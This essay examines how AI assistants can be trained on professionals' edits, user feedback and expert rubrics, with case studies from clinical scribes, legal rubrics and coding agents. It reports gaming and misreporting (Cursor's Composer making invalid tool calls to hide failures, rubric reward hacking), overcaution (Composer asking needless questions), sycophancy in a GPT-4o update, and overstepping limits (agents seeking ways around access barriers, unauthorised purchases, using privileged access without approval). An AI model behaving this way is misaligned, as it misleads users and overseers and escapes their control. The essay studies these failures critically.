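The models in this audit are old. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025) reports Google's reply that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the model was already in its third. Google released a fourth in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) adds that it is unclear which models councils use, so nobody can say whether this bias reached a real client's file.

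Tests of newer models give mixed results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models decide how urgently emergency patients needed care, using 9,346 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The decision differed within 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 treated a pair differently, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Gemini-3-Flash also rated the woman as less urgent more often, two models were close to even, and one rated the man as less urgent slightly more often.

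The same researchers found no such pattern for pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared how 17 models treated patients who differed only in race and sex. In the larger of its two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where the researchers couldn't exclude sizeable differences. Finding no bias on one task doesn't show that a model is unbiased on another, so a company or council that deploys a summarising tool should run the paired test on that tool.

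Rickman recommends that regulators require such tests. The Department for Education's new guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory, so it can't create that requirement by itself.

Some distortions are easier to catch for the person a summary describes. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied AI summaries of interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One man described early success at school, then an addiction connected to his family circumstances. The summary left out the early success and stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction. He would probably have objected at once on reading it. This is a good argument for letting social care clients read their summaries.

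### Which professional habits deserve copying?

Professionals have biases, and an assistant that copied them faithfully would reproduce those biases. Young and Matthews's pain study cites an experiment on white medical trainees, half of whom accepted false claims about how Black and white people's bodies differ. The trainees who accepted these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

A developer who wants to learn from professional practice therefore has to choose which habits to keep. One way is to ask who would be worse off if professionals gave a habit up. Three habits that clinicians and programmers described in interviews show how hard it can be to tell this from their behaviour.

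Some of the wording in a note that supports a bill helps the patient, such as a mention of failed physical therapy that gets a needed operation approved. But American insurers generally pay more for visits that deal with more complex problems, so a clinic can gain when a note presents an old illness as a current one. The patient gets nothing from this and may face a larger bill, and the next doctor gets a misleading list of diagnoses.

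An assistant should ask whether the therapy took place and record the answer, but it shouldn't make an illness sound worse because the payment depends on it. Clinicians' edits don't reliably show whether a note is accurate or exaggerated, since scribes sometimes turn a passing remark into a diagnosis and a clinician may have a financial reason not to remove it.

A hedge such as "likely due to diabetes" helps the patient if the doctor has real doubts. If the doctor has none, it mainly gives the doctor legal protection, and it may lead a colleague to repeat tests unnecessarily. If a doctor writes "likely" for every diagnosis, the next doctor can't tell which ones are in doubt. An assistant could keep the useful part of the hedge by naming the doubt, for example by writing that nobody has yet tested for a vitamin deficiency.

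Legal caution can also lead clinicians to leave things out of the record. Some clinicians in Lawrence and colleagues' study worried that a scribe would record complaints they hadn't addressed, which could expose them to legal action. Suppose a patient mentions chest tightness on the way out and the doctor deletes it from the draft. In an edit log, this looks the same as deleting a remark about the weather, but the patient is better off if the complaint stays in the record and somebody follows it up.

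Programmers who rely on tests instead of reading all the code often help their users. A good set of tests checks for past failures after every change, even when the programmer is tired. Users also get repairs sooner. But the habit also saves the programmer time and protects the employer. When a program fails, users who lose data suffer most of the harm, while the employer can cite the passed tests even if they never covered the part that broke.

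An assistant should run the tests and then report what they don't cover. It has less excuse than a programmer for not also reading the code, because programmers skip that step mainly to save time and an assistant can read much faster. The extra reading still costs money, so a developer might reserve it for changes that could do serious damage.

### How far to defer to professionals

The case for copying a norm is strong even when its purpose isn't obvious. Professions learn from mistakes that outsiders never hear about, and their members answer for the results in a way that neither an assistant nor a rater does. A habit that looks like paperwork may also be useful. In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, the British doctors Hassey and Gooch (2026) argue that AI scribes may remove moments when clinical thinking happens. They don't dispute an evaluation that found scribes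 saved two to three minutes per consultation, but they question whether it measured what matters. One of the New York doctors similarly described working out what was wrong with a patient while writing down the symptoms.

Patients seem to value this accountability as well. Patients at the fracture clinic trusted their doctor to use a scribe properly somewhat more than they trusted the health system to protect their data, and the carers in the York study cared a great deal about the social worker's check.

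However, the people who set professional norms benefit from some of them, and they seldom have to justify those norms to the people affected. Other norms are local custom. A hospital's preferred abbreviations may suit everyone who works there but confuse a patient who reads the note at home. An assistant can use them at that hospital, but it has no reason to use them at another.

Professionals should therefore usually have the final say on what a technical term means or which symptoms a colleague needs to know about. Where they stand to gain from the wording, a developer should get evidence from someone else before training a model on it. Patients and clients are the obvious source, though they have interests too. A parent under investigation may want a social worker to delete an accurate account of a neglected child. That parent should be able to correct a wrong date or add an objection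 to the file, but not remove the social worker's concern.

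## Training on edits and everyday usage signals

Once a company has decided which professional habits its assistant should copy, the most direct way to teach those habits is to train the assistant on what professionals do with its drafts. Edits and follow-up messages accumulate during normal work, so they cost little to collect, and they come from people who need the result. But an edit doesn't show why the professional made it, so a model can easily learn the wrong lesson.

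### Three ways to use an edit

If a doctor asks an AI assistant for a referral letter and edits the draft before sending it, the company that runs the assistant has the *context* (all the information the assistant had), the draft and the edited letter. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) analyses three ways to train on such records.

| Use of the edit | What training does | When the theory favours it |
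|---|---|---|
| As a text to copy | Fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to write the edited letter | Users usually fix nearly everything |
| As a preference pair | Teaches the model to prefer the edited letter to the draft | Users fix only some things, and the data cover the kinds of answers the model might give |
| As a cost | Rewards drafts that should need fewer changes | The amount of editing follows a simple pattern, and the model already writes good drafts fairly often |

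The proofs for the first two methods depend on an assumption about how people edit, which does the same job as the Bradley-Terry formula does for raters:

P(user turns A into B) / P(user turns B into A) = P\*(B) / P\*(A)

P\* is the probability that an ideal assistant would write that text in the same context. If the ideal assistant is four times as likely to write letter B as letter A, users are four times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has at least a minimum probability, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible answer in a single edit.

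One round of editing therefore removes at least a share γ of the distance between the assistant's usual answers and ideal ones. If γ is 0.9, at most 10% of the distance remains. If it is 0.2, up to 80% could remain, and a model that copies the edits will copy their shortcomings too, however much data it is trained on. Preference pairs avoid this problem because even a half-improved letter shows which direction is better.

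Misra and colleagues tested copying and preference pairs, but not the cost method, with AI models playing the users. Thorough users edited each summary to satisfy all of their hidden preferences, while partial users addressed only some at a time. The researchers then measured how much editing new summaries needed, relative to their length. The untrained model scored about 0.95. Copying lowered this to 0.54 with thorough users, but only to 0.93 with partial ones. Preference pairs did better than copying with partial users (0.83), but worse than no training with thorough ones (1.08). Combining the methods worked best for summaries, at 0.21 and 0.36 for the two kinds of user, although preference pairs alone did slightly better on emails.

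These simulated users cared about style, such as a brief summary or a professional greeting, so they didn't need to add facts the assistant couldn't have known. Doctors often add such facts. The theory doesn't represent them either, because its ideal assistant sees the same context as the real one.

### When the clinician knows more than the scribe

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians edited notes drafted by a commercial ambient scribe. The notes came from 30,000 consultations between 2023 and 2026, across more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit.

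That estimate is rough. An AI model flagged 57% of the notes. One of the authors checked 20 of the flagged notes by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 45.6%. With so few checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 52%, or higher if the model missed some ungrounded edits.

The researchers classified edits by asking three questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
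| Does the edit change medical content? | *Clinical*, such as "antibiotics" → "vancomycin" | *Non-clinical*, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| If so, do the model's inputs support the change? | *Grounded*, such as adding a diagnosis from an earlier note | *Ungrounded*, such as adding a test result the model never had |
| Would clinicians in general want it? | *Global*, such as correcting a wrong dose | *Personal*, such as "year old" → "y.o." |

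Even a correct ungrounded edit is a bad example to copy, because the model can't work out the right answer from what it can see.

No public collection of real edits existed, so Jeong and colleagues then simulated edits that other researchers could use, starting from MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. For each of 5,821 hospital stays, they gave small open models the patient's earlier notes and had them draft the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match a clinician's actual summary, first in medical content and then in style. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of these edits. Three reviewed each edit, and at least two of the three found it reasonable in every case.

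The team had GPT-5.5 split the changes to each summary into single-purpose edits and classify them. One filter undid the ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also undid the personal edits. The team fine-tuned every model on three versions of the summaries: the raw edited version and the two filtered versions.

### Better matches, worse accuracy

Training on the raw edits made all three models' summaries more similar to clinicians' own but less faithful to the patients' notes.

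| Model | Match to clinicians' summaries (0 to 1) | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A company that measured only the match would have counted all three as successes. The match improves when a summary includes what clinicians mention, so a made-up detail about the right topic can improve it.

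Filtering out the ungrounded edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. The models also wrote longer summaries. Qwen's average grew from 109 words before training to 220 after training with the first filter, so shorter summaries don't explain its accuracy.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries with the originals for ten hospital stays, without knowing which was which. They judged the original better supported by the notes in eight of the ten comparisons with the model trained on raw edits. With the first filter, the new summary was at least as well supported as the original in nine comparisons. With the stricter filter, this was true in six, and in five of those the new summary was better supported. Ten stays are too few to choose between the filters, but the results support the warning about raw edits.

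The filter is weakest at telling personal edits from global ones. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits (52%), which is about chance. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. On whether edits to Gemma's drafts were grounded or ungrounded, agreement was 78%.

This is partly because GPT-5.5 judged one patient's summary at a time. If a rheumatologist adds "moderate disease activity", the note alone can't show whether that is a habit or a norm of the specialty. A company could instead count how many rheumatologists make the same addition, then ask a few of them why. If nearly all of them do it, undoing the edit as "personal" would discard the kind of tacit norm the company wanted to learn.

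The simulation probably exaggerates the harm of raw edits in some settings. It increased the average length of Gemma's summaries from 192 words to 369, whereas clinicians at Irvine mostly shortened their drafts. MIMIC-III may also lack notes that the original clinicians had, which would make some supported facts look unsupported. The three models are also small, and larger ones might invent fewer details.

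Five of the six authors list Abridge, the scribe company, as an affiliation, and the sixth acknowledges its research support. Abridge stands to gain from a cheap way to train on customers' edits. The 30,000 notes are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the 45% figure. The finding that raw edits do harm is less convenient for Abridge, so it is somewhat more credible.

### A missing lab result

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a discharge summary from a patient's earlier notes, and the doctor adds "Potassium today was 5.8." The model didn't have that result, which came in that morning. A level of 5.8 is high enough to need attention, while 4.2 would be normal.

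If a company trains the model to copy many edits like this one, the model learns that summaries for such patients usually include a potassium result. It can't learn today's result from them, so it may write a plausible value such as 4.2, and a busy doctor could easily sign the summary.

Penalizing drafts by how much the doctor edits them doesn't discourage invented numbers. If the draft reads "Potassium today was 4.2" and the number is wrong, the doctor has to change one word. If it reads "Potassium today was [missing]", the doctor also has to change one word, and if it leaves the sentence out, the doctor has to add four. An invented number therefore never needs more editing than a gap, and it needs less when the guess is right or the doctor doesn't notice that it is wrong.

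Jeong and colleagues' filter would undo the edit, so the model wouldn't learn to invent a result, but it also wouldn't learn that the doctor wanted one. Undoing an edit could also restore a mistake. If the draft said "potassium normal" without support and the doctor replaced this with the real result, the filter might put "potassium normal" back.

The model should learn to leave a marked gap or ask the doctor for the result. A company could teach this by keeping the doctor's sentence in the training example but replacing the number with "[result not in notes: please add]". This goes further than the paper's method. Someone would also have to choose which facts get a gap, because doctors who see ten gaps in every summary will start to ignore them. When doctors often add the same fact, the company also learns what information the tool lacks. If it connects the scribe to the laboratory system,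 the model can copy the result from its input.

### Praise, replies and thumbs-up

Companies can also learn from users who don't edit anything. Pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining in the next message and continuing to chat are all usage signals.

Developers learned early that the choice of signal matters. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compares several signals for improving a chatbot. Using replies as the signal produced the most controversial messages, possibly because such messages provoke people into answering. A signal that combined the length of people's replies with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

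Follow-up messages contain more information but are hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that most follow-up messages contained feedback, which was rarely positive. The AI model they used to detect this feedback found only 36% of it.

Praise was a particularly poor guide in conversations from Chatbot Arena. Many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get past the model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. Rewarding every compliment would therefore reward some of the model's worst answers. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, which helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

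The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the ratings alone may not have been enough to cause the problem.

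Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test results and user response over the testers' concerns and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. It later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user numbers look good.

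OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, before they have acted on it. The expert testers spent much longer with the model and had a clear idea of how it should behave. Their vague unease was weak evidence of any specific fault, but it was a good reason to look for one before release.

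### A new model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has gone furthest in publicly describing how to train on everyday use. Most training for its model, Composer, takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct, concise code and additional rewards for style and communication. The model still picked up odd habits, such as writing long reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct some of them.

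*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' responses, because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond and turns the responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for new faults and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the feedback relevant because most of it concerns the version Cursor is still training.

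Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. Cursor doesn't say how many users took part or how uncertain these figures are. The gains are small, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

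Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to make an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second, Composer learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. Cursor doesn't publish the formula, but a simple one shows why this works. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, an edit that the user rejects loses 1 and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the agent scores better by asking, even if it already has all the information it needs.

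Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline. Penalizing questions heavily would have been a mistake, since agents in the SWE-chat logs seldom stopped to ask and users often had to correct them. The usefulness of a question is what matters, and one possible test is whether the answer changes what the agent does next. Somebody watching the session would notice that change, but it wouldn't show up in a count of questions.

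Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, and that each attempt shows the company what to fix. This is true of faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole or a duplicated function may go unnoticed for months, while the edit stays in the code and counts as a success. Cursor expects feedback to become slower but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished result. That may help with some of these faults.

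The Qwen Team (2026), another model developer, reports in *The Verification Horizon* a gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private coding test after training on users' feedback. The team considers users the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted. Composer's two tricks illustrate the team's caveat that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves, so developers have to keep revising their checks.

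Cursor has since become part of SpaceX. Its product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

### One person's habits or everyone's

A company could keep personal edits and use them to adapt the assistant to the person who made them. The clinicians in Iowa who missed their own "voice" might welcome this. But so far, the best test with programmers has found little benefit.

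*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) used 206 sessions by 13 developers from SWE-chat. For each developer, an AI model read most of the sessions and wrote a *skill*, a short file of instructions that the coding agent reads before it starts work. The model was supposed to keep only rules supported by at least two sessions. A rule might be that the developer prefers small changes to broad rewrites. The researchers then replayed the remaining sessions with an AI model in the developer's role, and another AI model scored the results out of 100.

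| Instructions for the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| The developer's own skill | 67.6 |
| Another developer's skill | 67.8 |
| One skill based on all 13 developers | 68.4 |

In this comparison, only the shared skill was significantly better than no instructions. It did just as well when the researchers left out the developer whose tasks they were testing, so its benefit seems to come from advice that suits most programmers. Two computer science students checked the personal skills' claims against the sessions and found at least weak support for about 87% of them, so even an accurate description of somebody's habits may not help much with the next task.

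Personal skills did better when the developer had done a lot of similar work. With at least six related sessions to learn from, they scored 10.2 points higher than no instructions and 5.7 higher than the shared skill. This result comes from only 12 tasks, and the simulation may not reflect what would annoy the real developer. Even so, it suggests starting everyone with shared guidance and adding personal rules only where plenty of evidence supports them.

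Users can also read, correct and delete a skill, whereas a company can't easily remove one person's habits from a trained model.

### Who can agree to training?

An edited record often involves several people. A doctor's corrected note describes a patient's illness, a lawyer's edits may reveal a client's strategy, and a programmer's session may contain code that belongs to an employer. The person who accepts a tool's terms can't necessarily agree on behalf of the patient, client or employer.

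A patient may also be happy for a scribe to write today's note but not for a company to keep the conversation and train AI on it. In the New York survey, even consent to the scribe fell sharply once patients knew more about it. A clinic should therefore ask about training separately, and a patient who refuses should still be able to have a scribe. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent in their account of training on users' sessions every few hours.

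Removing names solves only part of the problem. Huang, Du and Lan warn that coding sessions can contain passwords, private business information and identifying details even when the project is public. A skill can make this worse by gathering scattered details about one person into a lasting profile. They say companies shouldn't use such profiles to monitor employees or judge their performance.

That restriction protects the training data as well as the workers. Edits show who works slowly, who misses errors and who changes almost nothing. A clinician who expects a manager to count edits might make trivial ones to look careful, or stop correcting small faults to look efficient. The company would then be training its model on behavior meant to impress the manager.

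Hospitals and law firms could reduce the risk by keeping the full text on their own systems and sending the developer only a description of each problem, such as "clinicians often add a potassium result that the draft lacked". The developer would have much less to train on directly, but could still learn that the scribe needs access to lab results.

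## Turning field findings into written criteria and test settings

A finding such as "clinicians often add a potassium result" can also guide training. Somebody works out what the finding means and writes it as a criterion, and an AI judge then checks thousands of answers against it. This is slower than training directly on clinicians' edits because people have to interpret the evidence first. But they can ask why clinicians make a change, add exceptions, and leave out habits that only protect the clinician.

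### Rubrics written by professionals

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, has the best-known medical rubrics. Its 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, cover 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics. Instead of coming from clinics, some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people deliberately testing models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

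A newer test, *HealthBench Professional*, is closer to clinicians' actual work. It covers tasks they bring to ChatGPT, including documentation, and at least three physicians write and revise the criteria for each case. But physicians wrote the conversations for the test, so it relies on what they remembered to include. OpenAI also has physicians review example answers, more than 700,000 so far, and turns their feedback into rubrics (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026).

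For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the data company Scale AI recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. It asked them for questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients had put to them. The criteria draw on experience of real work, but again the experts wrote them at a desk.

Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as valid. Experts found it harder to agree on whether an answer met a criterion. When two of them graded the same answers to 101 tasks, their agreement was 0.589, where 1 is perfect. The better AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of physician-graded cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement usually leaves no majority.

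In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and 58.3 on HealthBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI believes noise now limits what HealthBench, the older test, can show about the best models. PRBench's top scores in November 2025 were 51% for finance and 50% for law, but the models that achieved them are now a year old.

Developers also publish general documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec, using many examples of how its principles apply in real situations. Staff can write principles like these without visiting a workplace, but a model still has to work out what a good professional would do in a given job. For instance, whether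 to write "patient denies" depends on whether the professional is a doctor or a social worker. Fieldwork could supply such examples.

### Converting one norm

Before anyone turns the Irvine clinicians' habit of calling a suspected cause "likely" into a criterion, they should ask when clinicians would leave the word out. It tells a colleague that the question is still open, so it has no place once a test has settled the matter. That gives two criteria:

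- If the evidence suggests a cause but doesn't confirm it, the note marks the cause as suspected.
- If a test has confirmed a finding, the note states it without a hedge.

The next step is to write pairs of answers. Suppose a patient with diabetes has numb feet, and the doctor orders a vitamin B12 test because a deficiency could also explain the numbness. One answer reads "numbness likely due to diabetes, B12 test ordered", and the other is the same without "likely". The first answer should win because the cause is still uncertain. Since the answers differ by only one word, a reward model can't learn a preference for length or layout from them.

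A second pair covers the exception. In it, an X-ray has confirmed a broken wrist, so "fracture of the left wrist" should beat "likely fracture of the left wrist". Without this pair, the reward model might simply learn to favour the word "likely".

The same two cases can also test a finished model. If each is worth eight points, three ways of writing would score as follows.

| How the model writes | Numb feet, cause unconfirmed | Broken wrist, confirmed | Total |
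|---|---|---|---|
| Always hedges | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| Never hedges | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| Follows the evidence | 8 | 8 | 100% |

If the test had only the first case, a model that hedged everything would get full marks. A real test would need many more cases, including some where the doctor never voices doubt and the only sign of it is the order for a blood test. The judge would also need the transcript and the test results, since the note alone can't show whether the cause was confirmed.

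Some of what clinicians know will still be lost. PRBench, for example, requires each criterion to be either true or false, cover a single point and contain everything a grader needs, and most readers should agree on the verdict. These rules help make grading consistent, but they make it hard to include norms that vary by workplace or that practitioners dispute. A criterion such as "Mention the family's dog if the child may want to read about it one day" would probably fail them.

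### What training on rubrics gains

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

adjustment = (answer's score − group's average score) / spread of the group's scores

If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when the reward is pass or fail. A model with a 10% chance of passing each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9^8). A rubric gives partial credit, so it can still separate better failures from worse ones.

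In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used this approach at the investment company Vanguard to train a model that rewrites people's questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria for an AI judge. The reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of the search results. With this reward, 44% of the groups of rewrites contained differences the model could learn from, compared with 6.5% under pass-or-fail scoring. Search results improved by up to 6%. The experiment shows that a small amount of expert judgment can improve training, but it didn't test whether this improves an adviser's work, because the training and test questions came from a public general-knowledge set.

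*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison of who should write the criteria. The researchers trained a small model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench cases held out of training.

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
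| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria did no better than criteria that an AI model wrote from a good reference answer. Later systems need even less from experts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had AI models write and refine the criteria without human labels. The model they trained this way did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with the best rival method.

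Developers may therefore not need experts to write down medical knowledge that a good reference answer already contains. They may still need experts to state tacit norms, which the reference answer may also leave out. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as "the answer is concise", and these did worse than criteria written for each prompt. A field finding reduced to "is appropriately cautious" would probably have the same weakness.

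### Meeting the letter of a criterion

A model can learn to earn points without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and checked the results with three stronger AI judges. Many of the medical model's gains were false when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Early in training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria the model had just started to get credit for, and by the end they rejected 65%. A better training judge kept the figure between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and their main evaluation, so some of their gains may be false too.

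The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer merely implied, or for being roughly on topic. For instance, a judge might see "B12 test ordered" and decide that the note had marked diabetes as a suspected cause. Requiring the judge to quote the words that mark it as suspected would make this mistake easier to catch.

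A stronger training judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run that used one, the three checking judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria is the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. They didn't test this by changing the balance, and the main experiments used a small model with one training run per setting. But the pattern is a concern for anyone working from field findings, because many of those findings are about restraint. Clinicians at Irvine, for example, mostly shortened their drafts,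 and a rubric that lists only what to include would push a scribe toward longer ones.

On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points from an answer for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by about 3.5 points on average. Using the same penalty for all users is crude, because hospital doctors in the English pilot wanted more detail than GPs did. Developers can also make the criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing flawed criteria before training starts.

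### Norms that a single answer can't show

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent at the start of a session not to touch the payment settings. Forty messages later a test fails, and the quickest fix is to change those settings. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the agent obeyed, as with the broken instructions in the coding logs.

This norm should therefore be tested in a long simulated session rather than with a rubric applied to one answer. The agent gets a copy of a real project, and a simulated user states the rule early on. Much later, the agent runs into a problem that changing the settings would fix. It passes if it finds another fix or asks for permission, and fails if it changes the settings anyway. A program checks the files afterwards. In a second version of the test, the user lifts the restriction halfway through, and an agent that still refuses to change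 the settings should fail.

OpenAI runs broadly similar tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. It makes the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but always leaves a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. In a separate test, where the models met a barrier such as a denied request for access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built that test after it finished training Astra, so the test can't have been part of the training.

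The workplace figures cover only unwanted outcomes, so an agent that asked permission for everything could score well on them. Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions when its reward made that the safer choice. A simulated workplace should also measure how often the agent asks questions it already has the answers to.

OpenAI designed these settings to tempt the models into mistakes, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in an ordinary office. It came closer to field evidence by simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. Other companies could build similar tests from their own session logs if the people in those logs agree.

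### AI judges have norms too

Even a well-written criterion can mean different things to different judges. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, using a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails to solve problems at a fictional company. In one scenario, a valued new employee asks for a private office, which company policy reserves for managers. The player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the employee and uses a rubric for each scenario to decide whether the email succeeded.

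People passed on 23.5% of their attempts, while the best AI writers, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed on 48% and 54% respectively. This doesn't show that people write worse emails, because GPT-4o set the standard. Players could also retry after failing, and some of their emails became curt with annoyance. Those who failed most often probably made the most attempts, which would lower the overall rate.

Nguyen and colleagues then had ten AI models rank the emails. Some emails reminded the new employee that he was already earning more than in his last job. Weaker models ranked these emails high, but stronger ones ranked them low, and the researchers found the argument tactless. In three of the five scenarios, stronger models generally gave higher ranks to more tactful emails, which got the message across without saying too much or causing problems later. The researchers defined tact themselves and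 used another AI model to score it, so their results can't show which models an experienced human resources officer would agree with.

A developer who switches to a newer judge could therefore change what the assistant learns without editing the rubric. Stronger models also agree with one another more, reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could be converging on a standard that people at work don't share. To find out, a company could have practitioners judge a sample of the same emails before it trusts the AI judge with the rest.

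### Revision, field cases and local instructions

Practitioners can catch many of these problems if they see what a rubric rewards. A developer could show clinicians the highest-scoring notes and ask whether they would sign them. If they wouldn't, the criteria are missing something. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a project in which a physician-led panel keeps refining yes-or-no criteria based on real users' questions. In another project, researchers started with a minimal rubric and revised it wherever its scores differed from human scores, and the result matched rubrics written by hand.

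Coyne recommends splitting judgments about AI answers into separate dimensions and deciding whose view should count for each. For example, clinicians could decide how certain a note should sound, and patients could judge whether they can understand the summary they take home.

Developers also need cases from real work that weren't used to write the criteria. Bansal and colleagues checked their AI judge against the experts' grades before training, but on the same sample of queries that had produced the criteria. A stricter check for a scribe would use recordings and signed notes from a clinic the developer hadn't studied. If the criteria predict which notes clinicians there accept, they probably reflect more than the habits of a single hospital.

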